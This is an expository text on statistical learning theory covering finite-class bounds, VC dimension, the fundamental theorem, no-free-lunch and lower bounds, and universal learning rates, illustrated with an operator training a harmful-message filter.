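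Under the same rule, a small adjustment to a very large model can have a short description. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers language models used to grade text. Training keeps the base model frozen and changes only a small add-on, which the method then compresses. Only the compressed add-on counts towards the description length, because the base model and the procedure for unpacking the add-on do not depend on the sample used for the bound.

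### Counting what was tried and discarded

People tend to use too small an |H| in this calculation because they count only the kind of filter they kept. Trying other features or other kinds of filter enlarges |H|, but trying ten training algorithms on the same class of linear filters does not, because whatever they return is already in the class.

If the operator used the sample to choose the 99 features from 3,000 candidates, ln|H| rises by about 432. That adds roughly 43,000 messages in the realizable case and 8.6 million in the agnostic case. If the operator also tried quadratic filters, which use squares and products of the original 99 features, each would have 5,050 parameters. Counting all the filters equally raises the realizable requirement from 222,498 to 11.2 million, even if the operator selected a linear filter. If the operator had fixed a language like the one above before training,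 the extra bit that distinguishes linear from quadratic filters would have added only 69 messages to the requirement for a linear filter.

The same calculation applies when a test set is used to choose among programs. *Learning Theory for Finite Hypothesis Spaces*, a set of lecture slides, describes a fictional contest in which Facebook scores 20,000 face-recognition programs on the same images. The winner is right on 98% of them, and the company already has a program that is 95% accurate. To conclude with δ = 0.001 that the winner is at least as accurate as the existing program, the company needs the winner's score to be within three points of its true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this with 4,223 images for a program chosen beforehand, but requires 9,725 for the best of 20,000.

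The count is harder when each attempt depends on earlier results, because the list of attempts is not fixed in advance. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using AI agents that train a model, check it on a validation set and decide what to try next. In one set-up, the agent learns only whether each new model beats the best so far, so the model that achieves the seventh improvement in 50 attempts depends on the validation set only through which attempts were improvements. There are about 14 million possibilities. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, the margin of error grows from 2.4 percentage points for the first model to 4.7 for the seventh improvement. Counting only the 50 submitted models would give a margin of about 2.8.

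An agent that sees exact scores could reach far more models, yet the one-bit agents did as well or better. Bertran and colleagues suspect that good strategies are short, which would also help explain why contests such as Kaggle's show so little overfitting. They condensed each agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave it to a fresh agent with no access to the validation set. The fresh agents largely matched the original results. The researchers acknowledge that the formal bound for such prompts is loose, because it counts every possible string of 32 tokens. But the experiment could still have failed, and it did when agents were given the validation data and told to maximize the score at all costs. Their validation results were more than 10% better than their held-out results at 38 of 102 checkpoints, and those gains disappeared when a fresh agent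 worked from a short prompt.

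## Measuring an infinite class by its VC dimension

If the parameters are exact real numbers instead of strings of bits, there are infinitely many linear filters, and counting them gives no sample size. Yet some infinite classes are easy to learn, and *Understanding Machine Learning* proves this for cut-offs on a single number. Suppose a filter flags every message from an account younger than a, where a can be any real number, and one cut-off, a*, is perfect. Consider the accounts just younger than a* that together send 1% of messages, and the accounts just older than a* that together send another 1%. If the sample contains a message from each group, any cut-off that fits the sample must fall within one of these two age ranges, so it mislabels at most 1% of messages. The probability that the sample misses at least one group is at most 2 · 0.99^m, so ln(2/δ)/ε examples, or 761 messages, are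 enough.

Cut-offs are easy to learn because they can label a sample in relatively few ways. A million messages, each from an account of a different age, have about 10^301,030 possible labellings, but cut-offs can produce only 1,000,001 of them. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest sample that the class can label in every possible way.

### Finding a VC dimension

A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some filter in the class produces exactly those labels. Two inputs have four possible labellings, and ten have 1,024. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if there is no largest. Labels for half of a shattered set give the operator no information about the other half, because for every way of labelling the other half, some filter in the class produces those labels and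 also fits the ones already seen.

Proving that a class has dimension d requires finding one set of d inputs that the class shatters and showing that it shatters no set of d + 1 inputs.

The class of cut-offs on account age has VC dimension 1. It shatters a set of one message, because a cut-off above the account's age flags the message and a cut-off below does not. It cannot shatter any set of two, because a cut-off that flags the message from the older account also flags the one from the younger. With accounts 3 and 10 days old, for example, no cut-off flags only the message from the 10-day-old account.

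An interval filter flags messages whose length lies between two limits. Given two messages of different lengths, an interval can contain both, neither, or either one alone, so the class shatters them. No interval can contain the shortest and longest of three messages without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. Blumer and colleagues show by the same reasoning that a filter with up to s separate intervals has VC dimension 2s. With 2s + 1 messages in order of length, flagging every other message, starting with the first, would require s + 1 intervals.

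An axis-aligned rectangle flags a message if two features both lie within set ranges. The class of these rectangles shatters four points arranged in a diamond, one each at the top, bottom, left and right, because the smallest rectangle around any subset leaves out the other points. The class cannot shatter any set of five points. A leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point account for at most four of the five, and every rectangle that contains them also contains the rest. No rectangle can therefore label those points 1 and the rest 0, so the VC dimension is 4. One shattered set of four is enough for this result, even though rectangles do not shatter every set of four. For example, they cannot shatter the corners of an axis-aligned square, because a rectangle that contains two opposite corners contains all four.

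With n features, boxes of this kind have VC dimension 2n, while halfspaces, the regions flagged by linear filters with an offset, have VC dimension n + 1. The operator's linear filters use 99 features, so their VC dimension is 100. They shatter a set of 100 messages consisting of one message whose features are all zero and 99 messages that each have a different feature equal to 1 and the rest zero. The filter's total is the offset for the all-zero message, and the offset plus one weight for each of the others, so the operator can choose the sign of every total freely. No set of 101 messages can be shattered, because by Radon's theorem any 101 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no linear filter can flag all of one group and none of the other.

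The VC dimension also depends on which inputs are possible. If one of the 99 features is always the sum of two others, the inputs span only 98 dimensions and the VC dimension drops to 99. *The VC-Dimension and Point Configurations in R^d* (Iosevich, Magyar and colleagues, 2025) studies a geometric version of this effect, using rules that label a point 1 if it lies exactly on a circle of a fixed radius. These rules have VC dimension 3 on the whole plane. On some subsets of the plane with fractal dimension 2, the VC dimension is at most 2 if both the points and the circles' centres must come from the subset.

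### One parameter, infinite dimension

In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of parameters: one for a cut-off, two for an interval, four for a rectangle and 100 for a linear filter. This is common but not always true. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the standard counterexample, a class of rules with one parameter θ and infinite VC dimension. Each rule labels a number x as 1 if sin(θx) is positive and 0 otherwise.

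One proof of this uses the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. To produce a given labelling, we start with 1, add 10^i for every point 10^(−i) that should be labelled 0, and multiply the total by π to get θ. For the labels 1, 0, 1 on the first three points, θ = 101π. At 0.1, θx is 10.1π, whose sine is positive because it equals the sine of 0.1π. At 0.01, θx is 1.01π, whose sine is negative, and at 0.001 it is 0.101π, whose sine is positive. The method works for any number of points because the decimal digits of θ/π encode the labels.

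This trick works only if θ has unlimited precision. A finite class has a VC dimension of at most log₂|H|, since shattering d points takes 2^d different filters. If θ is stored in 32 bits, the dimension is therefore at most 32, and the finite-class formula for the realizable case gives a sample size of 2,909. The dimension can be far below log₂|H|. A class of a million cut-offs has dimension 1, and the operator's stored linear filters have dimension at most 100, although log₂|H| is 3,200.

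The usual limits on VC dimension don't apply to the sine rule because it can change its answer arbitrarily often. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (2026) shows that rules that flag at most K separate pieces of a line cannot shatter 2K + 1 points, because alternating labels would require K + 1 pieces. The number of pieces the sine rule flags between 0 and 1 grows without limit as θ increases.

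A general condition from logic, *o-minimality*, excludes this behaviour. In an o-minimal structure, the permitted formulas can define only those sets of real numbers that are finite collections of points and intervals. *Lipschitzian SLLNs for random functions* (2026) notes that any family of sets defined by one such formula with adjustable parameters has a finite VC dimension. This covers formulas built from polynomials and the exponential function, but not formulas that use the sine over the whole line, because the sine is zero at infinitely many separate points.

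### Counting labellings

The *growth function*, τ(m), is the largest number of different labellings that a class can produce on m inputs. For cut-offs it is m + 1, and for intervals it is 1 + m(m + 1)/2. Up to m = d, it equals 2^m by the definition of the VC dimension. The *Sauer–Shelah lemma* limits it beyond that point:

τ(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d for m ≥ d ≥ 1,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m, and e ≈ 2.718. Growth is exponential up to the VC dimension and at most polynomial afterwards. For the operator's class, with d = 100 and m = 1,000,000, the limit is about 10^443 labellings, out of about 10^301,030 possible ones. Norbert Sauer proved the lemma in answer to a problem posed by Paul Erdős, while Saharon Shelah, with Micha Perles, needed it for work in mathematical logic.

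The proof shows the slightly stronger result that the number of labellings a class produces on a set of inputs is at most the number of subsets it shatters, counting the empty set. For example, cut-offs on three messages produce four labellings and shatter four subsets: the empty set and the three single messages.

The proof is by induction on the number of inputs. We set aside one input, x, and assume the claim holds for the remaining inputs. Each labelling of the remaining inputs extends to x in one way or both, so the total number of labellings is A + B, where A is the number of labellings of the remaining inputs and B is the number of those that extend both ways. By assumption, A is at most the number of shattered subsets that leave out x, and B is at most the number of subsets shattered by the labellings it counts. If those labellings shatter a subset, the full class shatters that subset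 with x added, because each of them extends to both labels of x. So B is at most the number of shattered subsets that include x, and A + B is at most the number of all shattered subsets. No shattered subset has more than d members, so A + B is at most the sum in the lemma, which counts all subsets of up to that size.

### Replacing the true risk with a second sample

Replacing |H| with τ(m) in the union bound fails because two filters that label the sample identically can have very different true risks, so the number of labellings on the sample does not limit the number of gaps to control. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by comparing the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, a technique known as *symmetrization*.

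Let S be the operator's sample and S′ a hypothetical independent sample of m further messages. Suppose some filter's empirical risk on S differs from its true risk by more than ε, and choose one such filter without using S′. If m is at least 2/ε², or 20,000 for the operator, Chebyshev's inequality implies that this filter's error rate on S′ is within ε/2 of its true risk with probability at least one half. In that case, its error rates on S and S′ differ by more than ε/2. The probability that such a filter exists is therefore at most twice the probability that some filter's error rates on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. This second probability doesn't involve the true risk, and it depends on the filters only through the labels they give the 2m messages.

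Next, we pair each message in S with the message in the same position in S′, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its members. All 2m messages are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping changes no probabilities. We then hold the 2m messages fixed, so only the coins are random. For any one filter, a pair contributes nothing to the difference in error rates if the filter is right on both messages or wrong on both. Otherwise it contributes plus or minus 1, with equal chances. The difference is the average of these m independent contributions, and its expected value is zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, adjusted for values from −1 to 1, the probability that the difference exceeds ε/2 in absolute value is at most 2 · exp(−mε²/8).

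The union bound finishes the proof. Filters that label the 2m messages identically always have the same difference, so there are at most τ(2m) cases to add up, even if the class is infinite. Including the factor of two from the first step gives the *VC inequality*:

P( some h in H has |Lₛ(h) − L(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4 · τ(2m) · exp(−mε²/8).

With d = 100 and δ = 0.001, about 127 million messages are enough to put every linear filter's empirical risk within one percentage point of its true risk. The earlier bound, which counted the filters stored in 32 bits per parameter, required 11.1 million. The VC inequality requires more because its exponent is 16 times smaller, which outweighs the savings from having fewer cases to add up.

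Other versions of the argument give other constants. *Understanding Machine Learning* has a shorter proof that bounds the average of the largest gap and then applies Markov's inequality. This leaves 1/δ in the margin of error, whereas the version above has only a logarithm. In *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*, Pestov (2011) quotes a formula that he calls typical but far from optimal. With natural logarithms, the formula requires about 1.2 billion messages for the same task.

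### The fundamental theorem

For yes/no labels and the 0–1 loss, the *fundamental theorem of statistical learning* states that the following are equivalent:

- H has a finite VC dimension.
- Uniform convergence holds for H, with one sample size for every distribution.
- Every ERM rule is a successful agnostic learner for H.
- H is agnostic PAC learnable.
- Every ERM rule succeeds in the realizable case.
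- H is PAC learnable in the realizable case.

If d is finite, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits τ(2m) to (2em/d)^d. The VC inequality multiplies this polynomial by a factor that shrinks exponentially in m, so the bound tends to zero as m grows. The sample size needed to bring it below δ depends only on d, ε and δ, so the same sample size guarantees uniform convergence for every distribution.

Uniform convergence with a margin of ε/2 makes ERM a successful agnostic learner, so H is agnostic PAC learnable. The proof uses the same three inequalities as for a finite class, and none of them requires H to be finite. The agnostic guarantee also covers realizable distributions, where L* is zero, so ERM also PAC learns H in the realizable case.

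The last step is to show that a class with infinite VC dimension is not learnable, even in the realizable case. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which the next section covers.

No algorithm can therefore make a class of infinite dimension learnable. Even a simple-looking class, such as the convex polygons in the plane, can have infinite dimension. This class shatters any finite set of points on a circle, however large, because a polygon with its corners at some of the points leaves out all the others. Blumer and colleagues describe a weaker sense in which polygons are still learnable, where the sample size may grow with the number of sides of the true polygon.

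The quantitative form of the theorem, which Iosevich and colleagues restate for the realizable case, places the sample complexity between

C₁ · (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε and C₂ · (d · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

for two constants C₁ and C₂ that are the same for every class. It shows how the requirement grows, roughly in proportion to d, but without values for the constants it does not give the operator a number. A later section takes up whether the factor ln(1/ε) is necessary. The equivalence itself breaks down for some problems with unlimited numbers of labels.

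### A condition about measurability

The VC inequality assumes that "some filter in H has a large gap" is an event with a probability. This can fail for an uncountable class, because probability theory assigns probabilities only to *measurable* sets. Blumer and colleagues therefore require the class to be "well-behaved", a technical condition on certain sets of samples. The condition holds if a countable part of the class can approximate every member closely enough. Linear filters meet it because the filters with rational parameters form such a part. Pestov considers it arguable that every class arising in the theory or its applications is measurable in a strong enough sense, and says this is why authors usually omit the condition.

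The condition is still necessary. Blumer and colleagues had a counterexample, adapted from Durst and Dudley, but it relied on the Continuum Hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues, 2026) constructs a counterexample from the standard axioms alone. Its class is a chain of sets of numbers, each contained in the next, so it has VC dimension 1, as cut-offs do. Every set in the chain has probability zero except the last, which contains all the numbers between 0 and 1. Yet any event that contains all the probability-zero sets has probability 1.

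Suppose the correct rule flags everything, and the learner returns the smallest set in the chain that contains all the flagged examples. If the sample lies within a set in the chain that has probability zero, the returned set fits every example but also has probability zero, so the learner is wrong about almost every new input. More data does not help, because at every sample size, any event that contains all these samples has probability 1.

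Campos and colleagues claim only that this consistent learner fails, not that their class is unlearnable. Pestov had shown that under Martin's Axiom, an optional axiom weaker than the Continuum Hypothesis, every class with finite VC dimension has a learner that succeeds. That learner goes through the class in a specially chosen order and returns the first member that fits the data. The proof that infinite VC dimension prevents learning needs no measurability condition.

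### A sample size for the linear filters

In the realizable case, symmetrization gives a much smaller sample size than the VC inequality, because the dangerous filters are those with a true risk above ε and no mistakes on S. With m at least 2/ε, such a filter makes at least εm/2 mistakes on the second sample with probability above one half. If someone reshuffles the 2m messages at random, the chance that all of those mistakes land in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2). Blumer and colleagues conclude that the probability of a bad filter with a perfect score is at most

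2 · τ(2m) · 2^(−εm/2).

They turn this into an explicit sample size, using logarithms to base 2:

m ≥ max( (4/ε) · log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) · log₂(13/ε) ).

For the operator, the part with δ is 4,387 messages, and the part with d is 80,000 × log₂(1300), or 827,544 messages. The bound applies to any algorithm that returns a linear filter with no mistakes on the sample. One example is the perceptron, an early learning algorithm that cycles through the examples until it gets them all right.

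This is 3.7 times the 222,498 messages from counting filters with 32 bits per parameter, even though the VC dimension was supposed to be the better measure. Most of the excess comes from simplifying the formula. Solving the failure-probability inequality directly, with (2em/d)^d for τ(2m), gives about 280,000 messages. To get an explicit formula, Blumer and colleagues reserve half of the exponent for δ, although δ accounts for only 11 of the roughly 1,400 bits the exponent must cover. That raises the requirement to about 600,000, and replacing the remaining expression in m with a simpler one adds the rest.

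The difference between 280,000 and 222,498 comes from the second sample. At 280,000 messages, numbering the possible labellings takes about 1,390 bits, compared with 3,200 bits for the stored filters, so the class is smaller when measured this way. But the bound on a bad filter's chance of passing undetected is now 2^(−εm/2) instead of e^(−εm), so each bit requires about 2.9 times as many messages.

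The VC bound does not change with the precision of the parameters. The bound from counting filters exceeds 280,000 messages from 41 bits per parameter upwards, and 827,544 from 120 bits. If the 99 features are all yes/no values, counting distinct filters gave 337,000 to 680,000 messages, and the VC bound is still 280,000. Each number is a valid upper bound under its own assumptions, so the operator may use the smallest. Counting assumes that one of the stored filters is perfect, whereas the VC bound also covers a perfect filter whose parameters need more than 32 bits, provided that the algorithm still returns a linear filter with no mistakes on the sample.

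For simple classes, an argument designed for the class can give a much smaller bound on the number of examples needed than the general formula does. Blumer and colleagues analyse a learner that returns the smallest box containing the harmful examples. Their proof uses strips along the box's sides, much as the proof for cut-offs uses two age ranges. The table compares bounds from such arguments with those from the general formula for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001.

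| Class | VC dimension | Direct argument | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on one feature | 1 | 761 | 8,276 |
| Rectangles on two features | 4 | 3,318 | 33,102 |
| Boxes on 99 features | 198 | 241,482 | 1.64 million |

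## How few samples can suffice

The sample sizes in the last section are upper bounds. They show that 280,000 messages are enough for the linear filters in the realizable case, but a better algorithm might need far fewer. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm, however long it runs, can meet the target with fewer than a certain number of examples.

### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem* concerns samples that are small compared with the VC dimension. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, states it for a class that shatters some set of 2m inputs. For every learner that receives m examples, there is a realizable distribution D for which

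P( L(A(S)) ≥ 1/8 ) ≥ 1/7.

The linear filters shatter a set of 100 messages, so the theorem applies to them for samples of 50. To prove it in this case, let D draw each of the 100 messages with equal probability, and toss a fair coin to fix the label of each one. Some linear filter produces every possible labeling of these messages, so D is realizable whatever the coin tosses. The learner sees at most 50 different messages, so the next message is new to it with probability at least 1/2. The sample gives no information about a new message's label, so the learner gets it wrong half the time. Averaged over the coin tosses and the samples, its error is therefore at least 1/4.

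If the learner's expected error, averaged over all labellings, is at least 1/4, then some labelling gives an expected error of at least 1/4. We fix that labelling. Let p be the probability that the learner's error is at least 1/8. The error is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 in the rest, so 1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8, which gives p ≥ 1/7.

A different learner may do well on this labelling and fail on another. The proof does not restrict what the learner returns, so it also applies to improper learners. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives the textbook version of the proof in a form that a computer can check.

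A class of infinite VC dimension shatters a set of 2m inputs for every m. So for any sample size m, there is a realizable distribution on which the learner fails to achieve an ε below 1/8 with a δ below 1/7. This is the missing step in the fundamental theorem. With the convex polygons, a million examples are too few when the inputs are two million points on a circle.

The name "no free lunch" also refers to a result that David Wolpert published in 1996. Wolpert counts only errors on inputs outside the sample and averages them over all possible distributions with equal weight. Every learner then has the same average error, even one that predicts the opposite of what ERM would. The learning-theory theorem establishes only that no learner succeeds on every distribution when the sample is too small for the class. It doesn't imply that all learners perform equally, and one can beat another on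 almost every distribution.

Sutherland thinks people can get a little mystical about these theorems and replies that the world is not uniformly random. Experience shows that some hypothesis classes work better than others, but the VC dimension does not identify which ones. If someone picked an arbitrary set of messages and reversed every linear filter's decision on that set, the resulting class would still have VC dimension 100 and the same guarantee, although nobody would expect it to contain a good filter. The operator's reasons for choosing linear filters have to come from knowledge about messages.

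### Hiding the information in rare messages

For the linear filters, the no-free-lunch theorem shows only that 50 examples are too few. Proving a lower bound that grows as ε and δ shrink requires distributions in which the informative messages are rare.

Blumer and colleagues get the part that depends on δ from just two messages, a and b, and two filters that agree on a and disagree on b. Message b makes up slightly more than a fraction ε of the traffic, and a makes up the rest. If b is missing from the sample, the learner sees m copies of a with the same label, whichever filter is correct. It must still settle on a label for b, and for one of the two filters that label is wrong. The chance that b is missing is about (1 − ε)^m, which exceeds δ if

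m < ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ).

The operator therefore needs at least 99 × 6.91, or 684, messages. This bound is almost exact for the class of two filters that disagree only about messages with links. An earlier section showed that 688 messages are enough for that class, and the argument above, without its rounding, shows that 687 are too few. The argument applies only to learners that make no random choices. If a learner has seen no messages with links and tosses a coin to decide how to classify them, it fails only half as often, so 619 messages are enough.

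Proving the part of the lower bound that depends on d requires a whole shattered set. Giving all 100 messages in the set the same probability, as Blumer and colleagues did, yields a lower bound of 98 examples, but this method can never yield a bound above 100, however small ε is. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues removed this limit in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* by giving one message in the shattered set a probability of 1 − 8ε and dividing the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1.

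In the operator's case, one message then makes up 92% of the traffic, and 99 rare ones share the other 8%. A sample of 309 messages contains about 25 rare ones on average. The learner can see more than half of the 99 only if the sample contains at least 50 rare messages, which has a probability below 0.0003. Otherwise, at least half of the 99 are missing. If coin tosses decide the labels of the rare messages, the learner's average error is then at least 8% × 1/2 × 1/2, or 2%. Its error on the rare messages cannot exceed 8%, so a calculation like the one for the no-free-lunch theorem shows that, for some labelling, the error exceeds 1% with a probability of about 1/7 or more, whereas the operator allows only 1/1,000.

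In general, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues prove that any learner needs at least

(d − 1)/(32ε)

examples if ε is at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100. For the operator, this is about 309. They made no serious attempt to find the best constant, and Devroye and Lugosi (1995) later improved it by a factor of 8/3, which raises the figure to 825.

A bound on the expected error gives an even higher minimum. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues cite a variant of their proof which shows that every learner given fewer than (d − 1)/(2eε) examples has an expected error of at least ε on some realizable distribution. A learner that meets the operator's target has an expected error of at most ε + δ, or 0.011. Substituting 0.011 for ε in that bound gives a minimum of about 1,650 messages.

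Since a learner must satisfy the bounds from both δ and d, the number of samples it needs grows at least in proportion to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, constructs a learner that matches this lower bound up to a constant factor. For the linear filters, the constants still leave a wide range for the number of messages needed, from 1,650 to 280,000.

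The range is narrower for some other classes. One example in Ehrenfeucht and colleagues is a filter that flags a message if it meets every condition on a list. With 99 yes/no features, each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3^99 such filters, and the finite-class formula gives 11,568 messages as sufficient. The class shatters a set of 99 messages, so about 1,640 are necessary. Here the logarithm of the number of filters is close to the VC dimension, and the formula's figure is within a factor of about seven of the smallest number that could suffice.

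### Telling biased coins apart

In the agnostic case, a single labelled example of a message may not reveal which label is better for it. Suppose all the traffic consists of one message, which reviewers judge harmful either slightly more than 50.5% of the time or slightly less than 49.5%. Choosing the wrong label raises the risk by just over one percentage point, so the learner misses its target. Its task is the same as deciding from m tosses whether a coin slightly favours heads or tails.

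The best method is to go with the majority. On average, the number of heads differs from m/2 by εm/2, while its standard deviation is about √m/2. The ratio of the two is ε√m. By the normal approximation, the majority is misleading with probability at most 0.001 only if this ratio is at least 3.09, so

m ≥ (3.09/0.01)² ≈ 95,500.

For small δ, the square of the required ratio grows in proportion to ln(1/δ), so the number of examples grows as ln(1/δ)/ε². The operator needs about 140 times the 684 messages in the realizable case, even though only two distributions are being considered.

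The VC dimension matters when there are many coins. Suppose the traffic consists of d equally common messages that the class shatters, and reviewers judge each one harmful with probability 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ, independently of the others. Each message appears about m/d times in the sample. If γ is around √(d/m), the learner sees each message too few times to tell reliably which label is more likely, so it chooses the worse label for a fixed share of the messages. Each wrong choice adds 2γ to the error rate on that message. The average excess over L* is then proportional to √(d/m), and reducing it to ε takes a number of examples proportional to d/ε².

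If the operator's sample of 23,900 is drawn from 100 distinct messages, each message appears about 239 times. The γ that makes the average excess largest is then about 0.024. With that γ, the majority label is wrong for about 23% of the messages, and the average excess is 0.011, the most that a learner meeting the target can have. By this argument, the operator therefore needs a sample of about 23,900. The single-coin argument gives a higher figure, 95,500, because it depends fully on δ, which hardly affects an argument about averages.

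In *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016) calculated exactly the lowest worst-case average excess that any learner can achieve. As m/d grows, it approaches a constant divided by √(m/d), and the calculation above puts that constant at about 0.17. The learners that achieve this minimum are voting procedures, much like the majority rule for coins. In large samples, the worst case for ERM differs negligibly from theirs. Sutherland quotes a textbook bound with cruder constants, which states that for every m, some distribution gives the learner an excess of at least √(d/(320m)) with probability at least 1/64. By this bound, 3,125 messages are too few for the operator.

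In all the coin examples, the labels are nearly random and L* is just under 1/2. An operator whose best linear filter errs on 3% of messages has an easier problem, so 95,500 is not a minimum for that traffic.

### The worst case depends on the sample size

These results are *minimax* bounds. They concern the smallest maximum error that any learner can achieve, where each learner's maximum is taover all distributions. The distribution can therefore depend on both the learner and m. In the realizable case, the worst distribution gives each rare message a probability of about 1/m. If the messages were much rarer, mistakes on them would add little to the error, and if they were much more common, the learner would see most of them in its sample.

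Suppose each of 99 rare messages has a probability of 1/1,655. With 1,655 examples, a learner that remembers what it has seen and guesses the rest has an average error of about 1.1%. With ten times as many examples from the same traffic, it has seen nearly all the rare messages, and its average error is about one in 740,000. The minimax bound at that sample size is still about one in 900, because it is for a different distribution, in which each rare message is ten times rarer.

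The PAC guarantee allows the worst-case distribution to change with the sample size. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) object in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that in practice the source of the data stays the same while the learner collects more. People usually measure a *learning curve*, the error on one source of data as the sample grows. To observe the PAC rate, they would have to measure curves for many distributions and keep only the worst error at each sample size. Experiments by Cohn and Tesauro in the early 1990s found errors falling much faster than PAC theory predicts.

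### Rates for one distribution at a time

In *universal learning*, the guarantee must still hold for every distribution, but its constants may differ from one to another. A class is learnable at rate R in the realizable case if there is an algorithm A such that, for every realizable D, there are positive constants C and c with

E[ L(A(S)) ] ≤ C · R(cm) for every m,

where E is the average over samples. Bousquet and colleagues prove that any class of at least three hypotheses has one of only three optimal rates. The error falls exponentially, like e^(−m), or in proportion to 1/m, or arbitrarily slowly. In the last case the error still tends to zero on every distribution. But for any learner and any rate that someone names in advance, however slow, there is a distribution on which the error is above that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

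The rate depends on the prediction game behind the Littlestone dimension, in which an adversary chooses the inputs one at a time. It is exponential if the adversary cannot force mistakes forever. Take cut-offs on account age in whole days. A learner can predict "harmful" until it makes a mistake, say on a message from a 500-day-old account. The cut-off is then at most 500, so only finitely many possibilities remain. The adversary can force any finite number of mistakes by starting with an old enough account, but not infinitely many, so the rate is exponential. If ages can be any real number, the adversary can force mistakes forever, and the best rate is 1/m, as it is for linear filters on real-valued features.

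A harder game distinguishes classes that can be learned at a rate of 1/m from those that require arbitrarily slow rates. The adversary presents one input in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and so on, and every labelling of each new group must remain possible. If the adversary can continue forever, the class requires arbitrarily slow rates. It can do so for convex polygons by always choosing new points on a circle.

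Some classes with infinite VC dimension are still learnable at an exponential rate. Suppose all harmful messages belong to one spam campaign, campaign number k consists of k different messages, and any subset of them may be harmful. Campaigns can be of any size, so the VC dimension is infinite and no finite sample size guarantees learning for every distribution. But the first harmful example identifies the campaign and leaves finitely many possible filters, which makes the exponential rate possible.

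For other classes, the minimax rate is a fair description of the error even on a single distribution. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Antos and Lugosi that such a class exists for every VC dimension d. For any learner of that class, there is a fixed distribution on which the expected error is above roughly d/(2m) at infinitely many sample sizes m.

The operator also can't use a universal rate to work out how many messages to collect, because the constants depend on the unknown D. The class of linear filters with 32 bits per parameter is finite, so its rate is exponential. The proof bounds the expected error by |H| · (1 − ε₀)^m, where ε₀ is the smallest nonzero true risk of any filter in the class. If ε₀ is one in a million, this bound stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until the sample reaches about 2.2 billion messages. The PAC guarantee for the same class bounds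 the error at 1% after 222,498 messages.

With noisy labels, the worst-case excess over L* across distributions falls in proportion to 1/√m for any class of finite VC dimension with at least two hypotheses that disagree somewhere. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found that ERM does better on any one fixed distribution. Its excess falls exponentially for finite classes. For infinite classes of finite VC dimension, the rate is o(1/√m), so the excess eventually drops below any fixed multiple of 1/√m, and no faster rate holds for every distribution.

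*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the analysis from ERM to the best possible learner. The same two games determine the rate for infinite classes. The agnostic rate is e^(−o(m)) when the realizable rate is exponential, which is slower than exponential but can come as close to it as desired. It is o(1/√m) when the realizable rate is 1/m.

| Class | PAC rate, realizable | Universal rate, realizable | Universal rate, agnostic | Agnostic rate of ERM |
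|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filters, 32 bits per parameter | 1/m | e^(−m) | e^(−m) | e^(−m) |
| Cut-offs in whole days | 1/m | e^(−m) | e^(−o(m)) | o(1/√m) |
| Linear filters on real-valued features | 1/m | 1/m | o(1/√m) | o(1/√m) |
| Subsets of one campaign | not learnable | e^(−m) | e^(−o(m)) | arbitrarily slow at best |
| Convex polygons | not learnable | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow at best |

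ERM cannot guarantee the best rate for the cut-offs in whole days or for the campaigns. Its definition allows any way of breaking ties, so a guarantee for ERM must hold even for a bad choice among filters that fit the sample equally well. For linear filters on real-valued features, ERM has the optimal agnostic rate, and a different algorithm could improve only the constants or the performance on particular distributions.

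## With and without a perfect hypothesis in the class

The lower bounds in the last section grow as 1/ε if one filter in the class is perfect, and as 1/ε² if the labels are nearly random. An operator whose best linear filter errs on a few percent of messages falls between these cases. The number of examples needed then depends on L*, and theorists worked out that dependence, up to constant factors, only in 2026.

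### One mistake or a small difference

Suppose the class contains only two filters, a good one and a bad one. If the good filter is perfect, a single mistake rules out the bad one. An earlier section showed that 688 messages are enough to detect an error rate of 1% in this way.

Now suppose the good filter errs on 5% of messages and the bad one on 6%, and never on the same message. Both make mistakes in the sample, so the operator has to find out which makes fewer. In m messages the bad filter makes 0.01m more mistakes on average. But the two disagree on 11% of messages, so the standard deviation of that difference is about √(0.11m). As with the biased coin, the average difference has to be at least 3.09 standard deviations if the better filter is to win in all but one sample in 1,000:

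m ≥ 3.09² × 0.11 / 0.01² ≈ 10,500.

With error rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, the filters can disagree on every message, and the same calculation gives the 95,500 messages of the biased coin. In general, two filters with risks L* and L* + ε disagree on at most a fraction 2L* + ε of messages, so the number needed is at most proportional to

(2L* + ε)/ε² = 2L*/ε² + 1/ε.

If L* is far below ε, the second term dominates and the excess risk falls in proportion to 1/m, which theorists call a *fast rate*. If L* is far above ε, the first term dominates and the excess risk falls in proportion to 1/√m, the *slow rate*.

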